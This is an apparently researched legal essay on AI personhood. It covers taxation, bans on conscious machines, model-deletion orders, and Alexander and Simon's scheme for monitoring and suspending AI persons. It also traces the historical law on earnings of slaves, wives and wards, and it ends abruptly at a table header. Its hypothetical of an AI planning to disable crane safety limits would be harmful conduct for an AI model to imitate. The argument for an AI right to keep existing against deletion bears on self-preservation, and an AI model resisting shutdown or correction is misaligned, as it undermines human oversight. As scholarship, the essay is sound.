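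A general tax would be much harder for such a being to challenge. If everyone, human or not, owed 25% of gross earnings, a judge would probably not exempt a being because it lived closer to subsistence than others did. In *Veazie Bank* and *McCray*, the Court told people facing oppressive taxes to seek relief through elections, which would be little help to a being that could sue but couldn't vote.

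## Can a government forbid artificial beings, switch them off or delete them?

A government can forbid, switch off or delete today's AI systems because they are property, and courts and regulators already take unlawful or dangerous property from its owners. No legislature appears to have banned building conscious machines, but one probably could. If the law recognised an AI as a natural person, deleting it would be much harder than deleting a product, though suspending it might not be much harder.

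### A ban on machines that might suffer

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the best-known proposal to forbid artificial beings. He called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

His main argument is that nobody can say how likely machines are to suffer, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or an account of suffering that would apply to hardware as well as to brains. If machines did suffer, there might one day be more suffering machines than people, and the harm might be impossible to undo. He thinks it is unethical to take a risk that large without being able to measure it. He also suspects that companies would have a reason to take it, since a system that felt bad when it failed, and couldn't switch the feeling off, might learn faster.

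The moratorium would come with a research programme on suffering, whose results could justify lifting the ban early or extending it past 2050. Metzinger admits that this research might lead to the first machine that suffers. The researchers would presumably have to stick to theory and the study of people and animals to avoid breaking the ban.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error, and describes the outcome he fears as human-like suffering on a global scale. But his argument doesn't require machines to suffer as humans do, since he allows that they might suffer in ways people couldn't comprehend.

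The words "knowingly risks" are a bigger problem. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which Rost cited against the state personhood laws. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems have subjective experience was 1% for 2024 and 25% for 2034. A developer who has read that survey and trains a larger model anyway is arguably taking a known risk. On that reading, the ban would stop most advanced AI research. If the ban covered only laboratories that set out to build a conscious machine, it would miss anyone who built one by accident.

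A legislature could instead ban particular design features. Scientists have listed features that leading theories associate with consciousness, and Alexander and Simon report no obvious technical barrier to building systems that have them. The ban's effectiveness would depend on how accurate those theories are.

The enacted state laws that deny machines legal personhood don't stop anyone from building them. Ohio's bill would declare AI non-sentient but wouldn't forbid anyone to make it sentient. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but doesn't prohibit conscious machines.

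Governments have banned the creation of certain beings before. In 2001, Britain made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo in a woman. A ban like this wrongs nobody who exists, since a being that has not been made has no rights to infringe. But a cloned child born in breach of the British law would have been a person with the same rights as anyone else, and a moratorium on conscious machines would need a rule for machines built illegally. If the government banned such machines because they would matter for their own sake, it could hardly treat one as illegal goods.

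### How many people want a ban?

Two American surveys from 2024 found very different levels of support for banning sentient AI. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,099 adults in November and December and found that 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In May, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 adults, of whom 31% agreed with a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience and 41% disagreed.

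Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Pauketat and colleagues left out people who had no opinion. Leaving out people who neither agreed nor disagreed in the other survey would raise support there, but only to about 43%. Chance isn't a good explanation either. Each person in the May survey saw a random seven of fourteen statements, so roughly 400 people responded to the one about a ban, giving a margin of error of about five percentage points.

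The wording probably matters more. "Sentient AI" may bring to mind a robot from a film. Dreksler and colleagues told people that subjective experience meant "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", which includes merely seeing or hearing and so sounds less alarming. Recruitment also makes a difference. When Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 users of Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, support for the ban was nine points lower, at 57%. In their representative sample, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, so some people may have been thinking of products they had used.

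Americans more clearly want some control, with 66% agreeing in the May survey that governments should regulate such systems immediately. More people agreed (41%) than disagreed (31%) that developers should never choose to build them, which suggests that some of the public would like companies to hold back voluntarily. AI researchers were much more opposed to a ban, with 66% against it. A legislator could fairly claim public support for restrictions, but surveys differ on whether a majority supports an outright ban.

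### Taking a model off the European market

The EU has the broadest power over systems that already exist. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model, and for this it can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. Under *Article 93* it can then "request" that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

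Although this is called a "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

Neither withdrawal nor recall requires deletion. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping an AI system from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from the businesses using it or disabling its use. A provider could withdraw a model from all 27 EU countries, keep the weights on its own servers and go on selling access in Brazil, so the model would lose customers but probably keep running.

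The provider also has a right to object. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on unsafe products. They are entitled to reasons for a decision and normally have at least ten working days to respond before the authorities impose it. The model has no right to a hearing, and customers who depend on it have no right equivalent to the provider's.

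### Orders to destroy a model

American regulators have required companies to delete AI models, though usually to protect people's data rather than to remove a dangerous system. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photographs after users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and the face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. WW, a weight-loss company, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms it had built on data from children under 13, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar term in 2023.

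The reasoning is that a fine or deletion of the data alone would let the company keep what it gained from breaking the law. Such an order can therefore apply to a harmless model. These three cases were settlements, so they don't show what a court would do if a company contested the order. If a model had learned from a billion lawful documents and a thousand unlawful ones, its developer would have a good argument that destroying it would be disproportionate.

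New York has included this remedy in a chatbot statute, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids operators to offer children chatbots with a long list of "unsafe" features, such as flattering them, encouraging them to keep secrets or claiming a personal relationship with them. The law firm Fox Rothschild identifies this text, S9051B, as the version that passed both houses.

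Under the statute, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data". Press reports describe the penalties differently, but the statute supports both Boston 25 News, which mentioned shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, and Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*, which added that companies might have to delete models.

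The deletion clause covers algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data, so it is narrower than the headlines imply. If a chatbot tells a twelve-year-old that she is the cleverest person it has ever met, the operator has broken the law, and a court could order it to stop. But the flattery didn't come from unlawful data, so the clause doesn't obviously apply. If the chatbot asks her, unprompted, whether she is lonely, and the company trains its next model on her answers, the attorney general could argue that the company obtained those answers through an unlawful feature and that the new model should be deleted. The statute also lets a court grant any other relief it thinks proper, so a judge might order deletion in other cases too.

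The law forbids outputs suggesting to a child that the chatbot "experiences human emotions", with no exception for a chatbot that does, and it refers to the chatbot's "non-sentient nature" as a fact. This is reasonable for the products now on sale, but it would be odd if a chatbot ever did have feelings. Like Ohio's bill, the law has no provision for what happens if the assumption is later found to be wrong.

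The American orders, like the European ones, bind companies. Everalbum could negotiate over its models because they were its assets, and a New York operator will get a court hearing for the same reason.

### Dissolving a company

A company is a legal person, so governments have some experience of ending legal persons. Alexander and Simon think AI-run companies are an easy case because a state's power to dissolve them already serves as an off-switch.

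They are roughly right about legislatures. In the Dartmouth case, Justice Story suggested in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the right to change the charters it granted. States began doing so, and modern company statutes usually include such a clause. In *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1881), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts use such a power to repeal the charter of a Boston freight railway, although the shareholders kept their rights in the company's property.

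Officials have less freedom. A state registrar can dissolve a company that doesn't file its reports, but the company can usually revive itself by filing them late. An attorney general who wants to dissolve a company for misconduct generally has to persuade a judge. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state's attorney general seek to dissolve the National Rifle Association, though he let her pursue serious claims of financial misconduct. He thought the "corporate death penalty" required a kind of public harm she hadn't alleged.

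Dissolving an LLC that an algorithm controls is also a poor way to switch the algorithm off. Dissolution ends only the legal person, so whoever winds up the LLC can sell the software, and a competitor could have it running again the same afternoon. To stop the software, a government would need a separate order against whoever held the servers.

### An AI with a right to go on existing

Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have warned that giving AI systems rights would stop humans from switching off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon disagree. They take no position on whether anyone should build an AI that qualifies as a natural person, but they conclude that if somebody does, American law could still require an off-switch.

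1. Humans have a right to life and security, and states must protect them from AI whatever rights the AI has.
2. An AI that qualified as a natural person would have a right to continue existing. The right would forbid permanent deletion and protect the AI's stored state and its unity as a single individual.
3. Suspension doesn't infringe that right as long as someone preserves the weights and state. It restricts the AI's liberty, which the law lets governments do to humans for public safety.
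4. When rights conflict, a court looks for the least restrictive measure that will protect people. If suspension is enough, deletion isn't justified.
5. The government must follow a fair procedure, with reasons, a hearing and regular reviews.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, which Alexander and Simon call a working hypothesis. No existing treaty gives a machine such a right, and the main international treaty on civil rights grants the right to life to "every human being". Alexander and Simon derive the step mainly from what a natural person would have to be. Their possible criteria include reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, sentience or consciousness, a settled inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. It would be strange to require a being to have a lasting identity and then let its owner destroy it on a whim.

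The third step depends on a real difference between machines and people. Nobody can freeze a human and safely revive her, and a prisoner loses years of her life, but a suspended AI would experience nothing and wouldn't age. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep. Suspension would still deprive an AI of some future opportunities, though they say it wouldn't. After thirty years, the AI would wake to find its contracts expired, its skills out of date and some of its human friends dead.

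### What the hearing would look like

Suppose an AI person runs the cranes at a port, and a monitoring system finds signs that the AI person plans to disable their safety limits. In the scheme Alexander and Simon sketch, the monitor is a specialised AI that isn't itself a person. It suspends the AI person at once, much as a health officer can quarantine a traveller before any hearing.

A board of humans and AI persons then looks at the evidence. The crane operator is unconscious, so an agent it chose in advance speaks for it. The board can restore the crane operator or keep it suspended, and can also order retraining, the nearest thing to psychiatric treatment. The agent can appeal. If the suspension continues, the board reviews it at fixed intervals, and the government may have to show each time that no new technique would fix the fault without damaging the AI's autonomy.

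A crime already committed would go to trial, with a higher burden of proof. Deletion might then be a possible punishment, but Alexander and Simon equate it with the death penalty and would apply the same standards to it.

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing three things: what that person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would prevent it, and what the government needs. This test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. A brief suspension would do the crane operator little harm, and a falling container could kill a dock worker, so under this test the government could probably suspend the operator first and hold the hearing afterwards.

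False alarms are the main weakness, because dangerous AI persons might be rare. Suppose 100 in a million are dangerous. If the monitor catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it suspends 99 dangerous AIs and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a much better monitor would still make many mistakes. The Supreme Court requires clear and convincing evidence before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of danger falls far short of that. Under that standard, the board would have to restore almost every suspended AI unless it had better evidence than the alarm.

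Alexander and Simon accept that detaining someone on a prediction may be the most controversial part of their scheme. They point to laws that let American states keep confining sex offenders who have finished their sentences if they are judged likely to offend again. The Supreme Court upheld such a law in 1997, so there is a precedent, though not a reassuring one.

### Suspension without end

Alexander and Simon concede that a suspension that becomes permanent is the same as deletion. Their safeguard is regular review, but Minnesota's confinement of sex offenders suggests that review can fail. By 2015 the state had confined more than 700 people over about twenty years and fully discharged none of them, although each had legal ways to seek release. An appeals court still upheld the programme.

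The pressure to keep a dangerous AI suspended would probably be stronger. An official who releases it will be blamed if it kills someone, and an unconscious being can't complain. If nobody finds a way to fix the fault, every review will reach the same result. A legislature could set a maximum term, but it would then have to release an AI it still believed to be dangerous. It could also pay for research into a cure, which Alexander and Simon suggest courts might require. That seems the more realistic safeguard, though the research might not find a cure.

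Somebody also has to store the weights. Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. This shows that storage is affordable. But a right to exist would mean little if it ended when a company went bankrupt, so the government would then have to take over the files, just as it would have to house the prisoners if a private jail closed.

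### Copies still running elsewhere

If the port's AI has a copy running at another port, suspending only the first does little to protect the public, because the copy has the same dispositions and may have the same plan. The government would want to suspend both, but the copy could reply that it is a separate person and hasn't done anything. If each copy must get its own hearing, a government that wants to suspend a thousand copies would have to hold a thousand hearings, or at least find a way to decide their common questions together.

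Alexander and Simon's criteria partly avoid this problem. They doubt that today's language models have the persistent identity that personhood requires, because one model runs as a huge number of short-lived instances. Their clearest candidate is a robot that has no backup and whose hardware stores its memory, does all of its thinking, and does no thinking for any other system. Such a robot would be one individual, and suspending it would stop it everywhere.

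But a being with no backup is also the hardest to suspend safely. If a robot's identity depends on one physical machine, a fire in the government's warehouse would turn a temporary suspension into a death. A state that took custody of such a machine would owe it something like the care a prison owes its inmates.

### Who judges, and who gets no hearing

The board would include AI persons, who might not be independent. An AI member might have been trained by the same company and on the same data as the suspended system, or it might belong to a competitor. The company that makes the monitor would also have a conflict of interest, because it could profit if the monitor suspended its rivals' AIs. Alexander and Simon suggest that one specialised government agency could run the whole process. Ordinary courts would need to hear appeals, since an agency that detains people shouldn't make the final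 decision on whether the detention was justified.

A more serious difficulty is that the scheme protects only systems that qualify for personhood. Alexander and Simon want moral alignment to be one of the criteria, and say that a system nobody could align would probably never be a candidate. Its owner could then delete it without a hearing, even if it were conscious and could suffer. A human, by contrast, has a right to life even if he is violent and has no conscience.

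The criterion is also likely to matter most in the cases that the hearings exist for. A government that wanted to delete the port's AI could argue that its plan to disable the safety limits proved it had never been a person. Alexander and Simon hold that no state may revoke a natural person's fundamental rights. That answers the argument for beings that a state has already recognised, but they have no equally good answer for a being that is still waiting for recognition when such a plan is discovered.

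A legislature could protect machines that can suffer even if they don't qualify as persons, as legislatures already do with animals. Such a law could forbid owners to make a system suffer, and might require a good reason for deleting it. The system's life would still have less legal protection than a person's, just as animal welfare laws generally let people kill animals for food.

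## How did the law treat the earnings of slaves, wives and wards?

Many legal systems have let people earn money and then given somebody else the right to it. Roman masters and American slaveholders owned whatever their slaves earned, and English husbands owned their wives' wages. The United States government treated many Native Americans as the beneficiaries of the income from their land but decided when they could spend it. All of these people had moral status, which nobody has established for any machine. But a state that wanted to control an artificial being's money could copy most of the same legal techniques.

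### The Roman peculium

History Revealed's *Could Roman slaves buy their own freedom?* reports that the jurist Gaius wrote in the second century AD that anything a slave acquired belonged to his master. But Roman masters wanted slaves to run shops, ships and banks for them, and a supplier had little reason to deal with someone he couldn't sue. The peculium, a fund that the slave managed but the master owned, helped solve this problem.

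Under the rules that the emperor Justinian's lawyers compiled in the sixth century, translated in *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932), a slave's peculium was what his master had set aside for him, so money he saved in secret didn't count. The master could increase the fund, reduce it or take it all back. It could include land, unpaid debts and other slaves, who could have funds of their own. A slave could have a peculium without a formal grant as long as the master left it alone, but he needed the master's express permission to manage it freely.

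*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that property law normally involves an owner and an asset. A slave who managed a fund, called a peculium, was himself an asset managing other assets. His master kept accounts with him almost as if they were business partners. If the slave spent money from the fund on the master's affairs, the master's debt to him counted as part of the fund, but if the master stole from it, the slave got no credit for the loss.

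### What the slave's creditors could collect

Under the oldest rules, a master took the benefit of his slave's contracts but couldn't be held to them. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of lawsuits, gradually gave creditors ways to sue him. *Book IV* of Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook for law students, gives the example of a slave who borrows ten gold coins from Titius. The slave uses five to pay off one of his master's creditors and spends the other five on something else. The master owes Titius the first five in full because he benefited from them, but he owes the other five only up to the value of the peculium, the property he lets the slave manage.

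The master deducted what the slave owed him before anyone else collected. Suppose the fund held 100 coins, and the slave owed 30 to his master and 150 to a cloth merchant. The merchant could collect only 70. If the master had known the slave was using the fund to trade, the merchant could bring a different action, in which the master and the other creditors shared in proportion to what each was owed. The merchant would then get about 83 coins and the master about 17, assuming the whole fund was invested in the business. If the master had ordered the purchase, or had appointed the slave to manage the shop, the master owed the full 150.

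Heine and Quintavalla count six such remedies in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*. The master's liability was unlimited in three and limited in the other three. Historians disagree about which kind came first, so the peculium may have been either a late refinement or an early compromise that favoured masters.

According to *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel, 2021), a slave's promises created "natural obligations", which were valid but which no court would enforce. Someone whom a slave had wronged could sue the slave only after he became free. Until then the victim sued the master, who could either pay the damages or hand over the slave. A slave handed over this way could get his freedom, even against his new master's wishes, if he raised enough money to compensate the victim in full.

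### Buying freedom, and the tax on it

Roman slaves often used the peculium to buy their freedom, even though the master already owned the money. The sale made sense for the master because a slave who hoped to be free would work harder, and the master could use the price to buy someone younger. A slave freed during the master's lifetime also kept the rest of the peculium unless the master expressly took it away.

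The master usually had to agree to the sale. From the second century AD, however, a slave could arrange for a third person to buy him with money the slave supplied, and could ask a magistrate to enforce the bargain if the buyer then refused to free him.

The Roman state taxed the freeing of slaves, or manumission, at 5% of the slave's value. The consul Gnaeus Manlius proposed the tax in 357 BC to his soldiers, who voted on it in their camp near Sutrium. Livy writes that the Senate approved it because the treasury was short of money. A commentary on his *Ab urbe condita* suggests that another Roman army had been releasing captives for ransom, which in law meant freeing slaves. The tax on a slave worth 2,000 sesterces was 100. The master was supposed to pay it, but he could charge the slave 2,100 for freedom, so slaves probably bore much of the cost.

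A slave whom a Roman citizen formally freed usually became a citizen too, though he still owed duties to his former master. This made Roman slavery easier to leave than American slavery for those who had a peculium and a willing master. Most slaves on farms and in mines had little chance of having either.

### Why Katz and Pagallo want a digital version

In *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), published by Britain's Society for Computers and Law, the technology lawyer Andrew Katz proposed a peculium for software that buys and sells. He worried about cases such as a program that malfunctions and overpays for everything. If the owner always has to pay, one error could ruin him and people may be afraid to use such programs, but if he never has to pay, nobody will trade with them.

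In Katz's scheme, the owner of a software agent could register it and set aside money for it in a separate fund, and the owner's liability would be limited to the amount in the fund. Anyone dealing with the agent could look up its owner, the size of its fund and how much of the fund was already committed to other deals. An insurer or bank would back the fund, and would probably want the full amount as a deposit until it understood the risks. The owner of an unregistered agent would be liable for everything it did. Katz would also lift the limit on liability for fraud and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone.

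Suppose the T-shirt agent has a registered fund of $1,000 and orders $5,000 worth of blank shirts that it can't pay for. The supplier can collect only $1,000, but it could have checked the register and refused the order. Limited liability is therefore fairer to the supplier than to an illustrator whose design the agent copied, because she never chose to deal with the agent. For this reason, Katz seems right to have confined his proposal to commercial liabilities such as contracts.

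The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo later suggested a "digital peculium" for robots that trade, for much the same reason: their owners might otherwise face financial ruin. Chesterman quotes Pagallo's description of the Roman fund as a "proto-limited liability company". That description suggests an objection, because governments can already create limited liability companies, and Chesterman thinks slave law is a poor argument for creating more of them.

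Heine and Quintavalla think the proposal borrows too little from Roman law. They would use several rules, as the praetors did, and let the owner's liability depend on what the owner had authorised the AI to do. One of the Roman rules, which could be useful for AI agents, made masters pay in full for anything that benefited them. Katz notes that this included reasonable food and clothing for the slave. By the same reasoning, an owner whose agent bought its own computing power would owe the whole bill, even if the agent's fund were too small to cover it.

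Katz wondered what had stopped a Roman master from emptying the peculium before a creditor won his case. One safeguard in the Digest was that a master who reduced the peculium by fraud was liable for it. A creditor would still have had to prove the fraud, so keeping the money with an insurer is an improvement on the Roman system.

Katz's digital peculium is a fund that would protect owners and the people who trade with their agents. It would not let an artificial being keep what it earns. Katz says the agent's income would count as the owner's, and the fund has no equivalent of the slave's chance to buy his freedom. He also doubts that the Roman system of rewarding slaves for good work would be useful for present software.

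### Slaves' earnings in the United States

American slave law had no general equivalent of the peculium. Louisiana was the main exception, because its law came from Rome by way of France and Spain. Under its Civil Code of 1825, a slave owned nothing except a peculium, the money or movable goods his master chose to let him have. Elsewhere the rule was that slaves couldn't own property. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 went further and forbade slaves to trade for themselves or to keep boats, horses or cattle for their own use, on pain of forfeiting them.

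Many slaves had possessions even though state law barred them from owning property. They sold eggs and vegetables, raised pigs and worked for pay at night, and their owners often allowed it because it reduced the cost of feeding them. After the Civil War, a federal commission compensated some former slaves for animals and crops that Union soldiers had taken, which meant accepting that the former slaves had owned them.

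Courts occasionally respected such property too. In a South Carolina case from 1792, a slave woman had paid her master an agreed monthly sum out of her wages and saved the rest. She used her savings to buy and free a girl called Sally. The master claimed Sally, since he owned everything his slave acquired. The chief justice encouraged the jury to find for Sally, arguing that the master had received everything he had bargained for, and the jury did so. Under the usual rule the master should have won, so the case is better evidence of what a sympathetic jury would do than of a slave's legal rights.

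An American slave's creditors generally had nobody to sue. The slave couldn't make a binding contract, and the owner was liable only if the slave had acted as his authorised agent. Many states also made it a crime to trade with slaves without their owners' permission. A shopkeeper who gave a slave credit was relying on the slave's honesty, whereas a Roman merchant could at least hope to collect from the peculium, the property a master let his slave manage.

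### Hiring out and self-hire

Owners who had no work for a slave often hired the slave out, usually for a year at a time. The employer paid the owner and fed and clothed the slave. In cities, some owners instead let slaves find their own work and collected a fixed sum from them each week, an arrangement called self-hire.

Frederick Douglass experienced both arrangements in Baltimore and described them in his *Narrative* of 1845. He sealed the seams of wooden ships and could earn $1.50 a day, or $9 in a full week. At first he handed all of it to his master, Hugh Auld, who sometimes gave him back six cents out of six dollars. In 1838 Auld agreed to let Douglass hire himself out if he paid Auld a fixed $3 a week and covered his own food, lodging, clothes and tools. By his estimate, Auld's fee and these expenses came to about $6 a week, so a full week's work left him with $3.

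In tax terms, Auld had replaced a tax of nearly 100% with a lump sum. Douglass now kept every dollar he earned above his costs, and he wrote that he was willing to work nights as well as days. But he owed the $3 even when rain left him without work, so he took over the risk from Auld without gaining any legal right to the money. Auld cancelled the arrangement a few months later, after Douglass went to a religious meeting outside the city and paid late. Douglass escaped to the North that September.

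Several states banned self-hire. A Virginia law of 1782 let a court order the sale of a slave whose owner had allowed it, so the slave could lose his home and family. Legislators objected to slaves living without supervision, and white workers disliked the competition. But owners liked the income, and the practice remained common. Charleston instead regulated hiring by requiring owners to buy a metal badge each year for every slave they hired out. The badges raised revenue and let the city check who was allowed to work.

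### Leaving slavery, and *Dred Scott*

An American slave who had saved enough to buy his freedom depended on his owner's honesty. Virginia's highest court said in 1829 that a court couldn't enforce a contract between a master and a slave, even if the slave had kept his side of it. An owner could therefore take the money and refuse to free him. Louisiana's code, however, let slaves make contracts for their own emancipation.

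State legislatures also made it increasingly hard for owners to free people, whereas Rome had taxed manumission. From 1806, anyone freed in Virginia had to leave the state within a year or risk being sold back into slavery. From 1820, an owner in South Carolina needed an act of the legislature to free anyone. Maryland banned manumission in 1860.

*Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) concerned Dred Scott's wages as well as his freedom. Scott's owner, an army surgeon, had taken him to live in Illinois and then in a northern territory where Congress had banned slavery. Scott later sued in Missouri, arguing that living in those places had made him free. During the litigation, the local sheriff hired him out and held his wages until the courts decided who was entitled to them.

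The Supreme Court ruled against Dred Scott by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Taney held that Black Americans descended from slaves couldn't be US citizens, even if they were free. Scott had sued in federal court as a citizen of one state against a citizen of another, so by Taney's reasoning the court should never have heard his case. A free Black carpenter in Pennsylvania whose Maryland customer hadn't paid him couldn't sue in federal court on that basis either, though he could try a state court.

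Taney also held that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the territories, partly because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process of law. On this reading, the Constitution protected the owner's claim to Scott but gave Scott no way to make a claim of his own. Justice Curtis, whose history was more accurate than Taney's, pointed out in dissent that free Black men could vote in five of the original states when the Constitution was ratified, so they were among the people who adopted it. The Fourteenth Amendment overturned the ruling on citizenship in 1868.

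Scott's owners transferred his family to a man who freed them a few weeks after the decision. The former owner then claimed the wages the sheriff had been holding.

### A wife's wages under coverture

Coverture was the common-law rule that merged a wife's legal identity and most of her property into her husband's. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that "the very being or legal existence of the woman is suspended during the marriage". A wife's cash and furniture became her husband's property when they married, and her wages became his as soon as she earned them. He could collect the rent from her land, but he couldn't sell the land without her consent.

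The novelist Caroline Norton left her husband in 1836 and supported herself by writing, but the law still gave him a claim to what her publishers paid her. In an open letter to Queen Victoria in 1855, she complained that whether a wife weeded potatoes or kept a school, her salary belonged to her husband.

Under coverture, a wife's creditors could sue her husband. He took on the debts she had brought into the marriage and generally had to pay for "necessaries", such as food and clothing suited to her position. A shopkeeper who sold a wife a winter coat on credit could often collect the full price from her husband. If he sold her a diamond necklace that her husband had forbidden her to buy, he would probably get nothing, since she couldn't be held to the contract herself.

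Rich families could avoid much of this by using a trust. A father might give £10,000 to trustees for his daughter's "separate use", and the trustees would pay her the income. As with a peculium, someone else held title to the fund, but the daughter was in a much stronger position than a slave. Her husband couldn't take the money, his creditors couldn't reach it, and a court would make the trustees pay her. A trust required lawyers and capital, so it was little use to a woman who earned ten shillings a week in a mill.

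The usual way out of coverture was the husband's death. Until 1857, a full divorce in England, one that allowed remarriage, required a private act of Parliament, and only four women obtained one. American states made divorce easier, to varying degrees.

### What the property and earnings acts changed

The early married women's property acts protected inherited wealth more than wages. Mississippi's act of 1839 let a wife own property in her own name, and most of its sections dealt with slaves. Her husband's creditors could no longer seize her slaves to pay his debts, but he still directed their labour and received what they produced. The law denied the slaves their own earnings.

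New York's act of 1848 let a wife keep the property she brought into a marriage, along with its rents and profits, but did not cover her wages. Massachusetts gave wives control of their earnings in 1855. New York did the same in 1860 for work that a wife did on her "sole and separate account".

Judges had wide latitude in interpreting those words. In *Birkbeck v. Ackroyd* (1878), a husband sued a mill owner for wages that he, his wife and their children had earned. New York's highest court held that when a couple worked together to support the family, and the wife hadn't shown that she meant to keep her earnings separate, her wages still belonged to her husband despite the statute. Husbands usually also kept the right to their wives' housework and to any work their wives did in the husbands' businesses.

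England moved in similar stages. An act of 1857 let a wife whose husband had deserted her ask for an order protecting what she earned afterwards. The Married Women's Property Act 1870 gave every wife the earnings from her own job or business and any savings from them. The act of 1882, which took effect in 1883, extended this to nearly all her property and let her sue in her own name.

The 1882 act also made a wife liable on her contracts, but only "to the extent of her separate property". If she owed a dressmaker £150 and had £100 of her own, the dressmaker could take the £100 but couldn't have her imprisoned for the rest. This was rather like the limit on a peculium, except that she owned the money and her husband couldn't take it. England gave married women the ordinary liability of an adult in 1935.

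British tax law treated a wife's income as her husband's until 1990, more than a century after she had become its legal owner. For most of that time he was normally responsible for reporting it, which shows that a government can recognise someone as an owner and still tax her through another person.

### Native Americans as wards

A ward is a person whose affairs the law places under another's control, supposedly for the ward's benefit. Chief Justice Marshall applied the idea to Native American tribes in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831). Georgia was trying to impose its laws on Cherokee land, and the Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop it. They sued as a foreign state, a status that would have let them bring the case directly to the Court. Marshall held that they were instead a "domestic dependent nation" whose relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian",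 so the Court couldn't hear the case. As in *Dred Scott*, the plaintiffs lost because of their legal status. The following year, in a missionary's case, the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court treated wardship as a source of federal power. Congress had made it a federal crime for one Native American to murder another on a reservation, though no clause of the Constitution plainly allowed this. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that the tribes were "wards of the nation" whose weakness gave the government a duty to protect them and, with it, the power to govern them. The Court admitted that the government's own conduct had caused much of that weakness, so its argument allows a guardian to gain authority over people by making them dependent.

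Wardship came to cover individuals' money through the General Allotment Act of 1887. The government divided much of the tribes' land into individual plots and held them in trust, at first for 25 years. Officials leased the plots for grazing, timber and oil and paid the rent into what became known as Individual Indian Money accounts. The landowner was entitled to the money, but an owner whom officials considered incompetent needed their permission to withdraw it. Wages from ordinary jobs off the reservation usually did not go into these accounts.

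The Osage of Oklahoma were among the richest people affected, because their tribe owned the oil under its land. A federal law of 1921 limited most Osage adults who had no certificate of competency to $1,000 every three months, however much the oil brought in. Local courts appointed white guardians to manage money for many of them, and some guardians robbed or murdered their wards.

A shopkeeper who gave credit to someone with a trust account couldn't collect from it unless the Secretary of the Interior agreed. This rule protected landowners from people who tricked them into debt, but it also made it hard to borrow for seed or a tractor, because landowners couldn't offer their main asset as security.

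From 1906, the Secretary could end the trust early and give a landowner full title after finding the landowner "competent". Full title brought legal independence, but it also made the land taxable and easy to sell. Officials sometimes issued it to people who hadn't asked for it, and many of them soon lost their land to tax collectors, creditors or swindlers.

Citizenship didn't end the trusts. The Supreme Court had held in 1916 that a Native American could be both a citizen and a ward, and when Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, it left federal control of their property in place. A 1934 law then extended the remaining trusts indefinitely.

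### *Cobell* and the missing records

Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued the government in 1996 over its management of the accounts. She wanted it to work out how much it had collected for and paid to each person since 1887. The courts agreed that the government had failed in its duties as a trustee, but the government had lost or destroyed so many records that a full accounting was probably impossible.

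This left the two sides far apart on how much money was missing. In 2008 the plaintiffs argued that the government owed $47 billion, while the government maintained that the errors were small. The judge awarded $455.6 million, and an appeals court set that award aside the next year.

The parties settled in December 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the settlement a year later. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders and the costs of the case. Up to $1.9 billion was for buying small shares in plots of land that had passed to dozens or even hundreds of heirs, and returning them to the tribes. Each person in the first group of claimants received $1,000 for the government's failure to account for the money. A second group, with claims of mismanagement of their land and funds, received at least $800 each. Many people belonged to both groups.

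Everyone in the group got the same $1,000, whether the government had lost $20 of their money or $200,000. Without the records, nobody could have matched the payments to the losses much more closely. The account holders had a right to the income that no slave ever had, and they could take their trustee to court, but they still waited more than thirteen years for an offer. If a government held money for an artificial being that couldn't inspect its own account, the account would need an outside auditor from the start.

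### Following 100 units

Suppose a Roman slave, a wife and a ward each bring in 100 units and each owe a shopkeeper 150 for goods bought without anyone's permission. The slave also owes his master 30, and his master didn't know about the purchase. The wife lives before the earnings acts. The ward's 100 is rent from land held in trust.

| Regime | Who held title | Who could spend it | What the shopkeeper could collect | How a person left |
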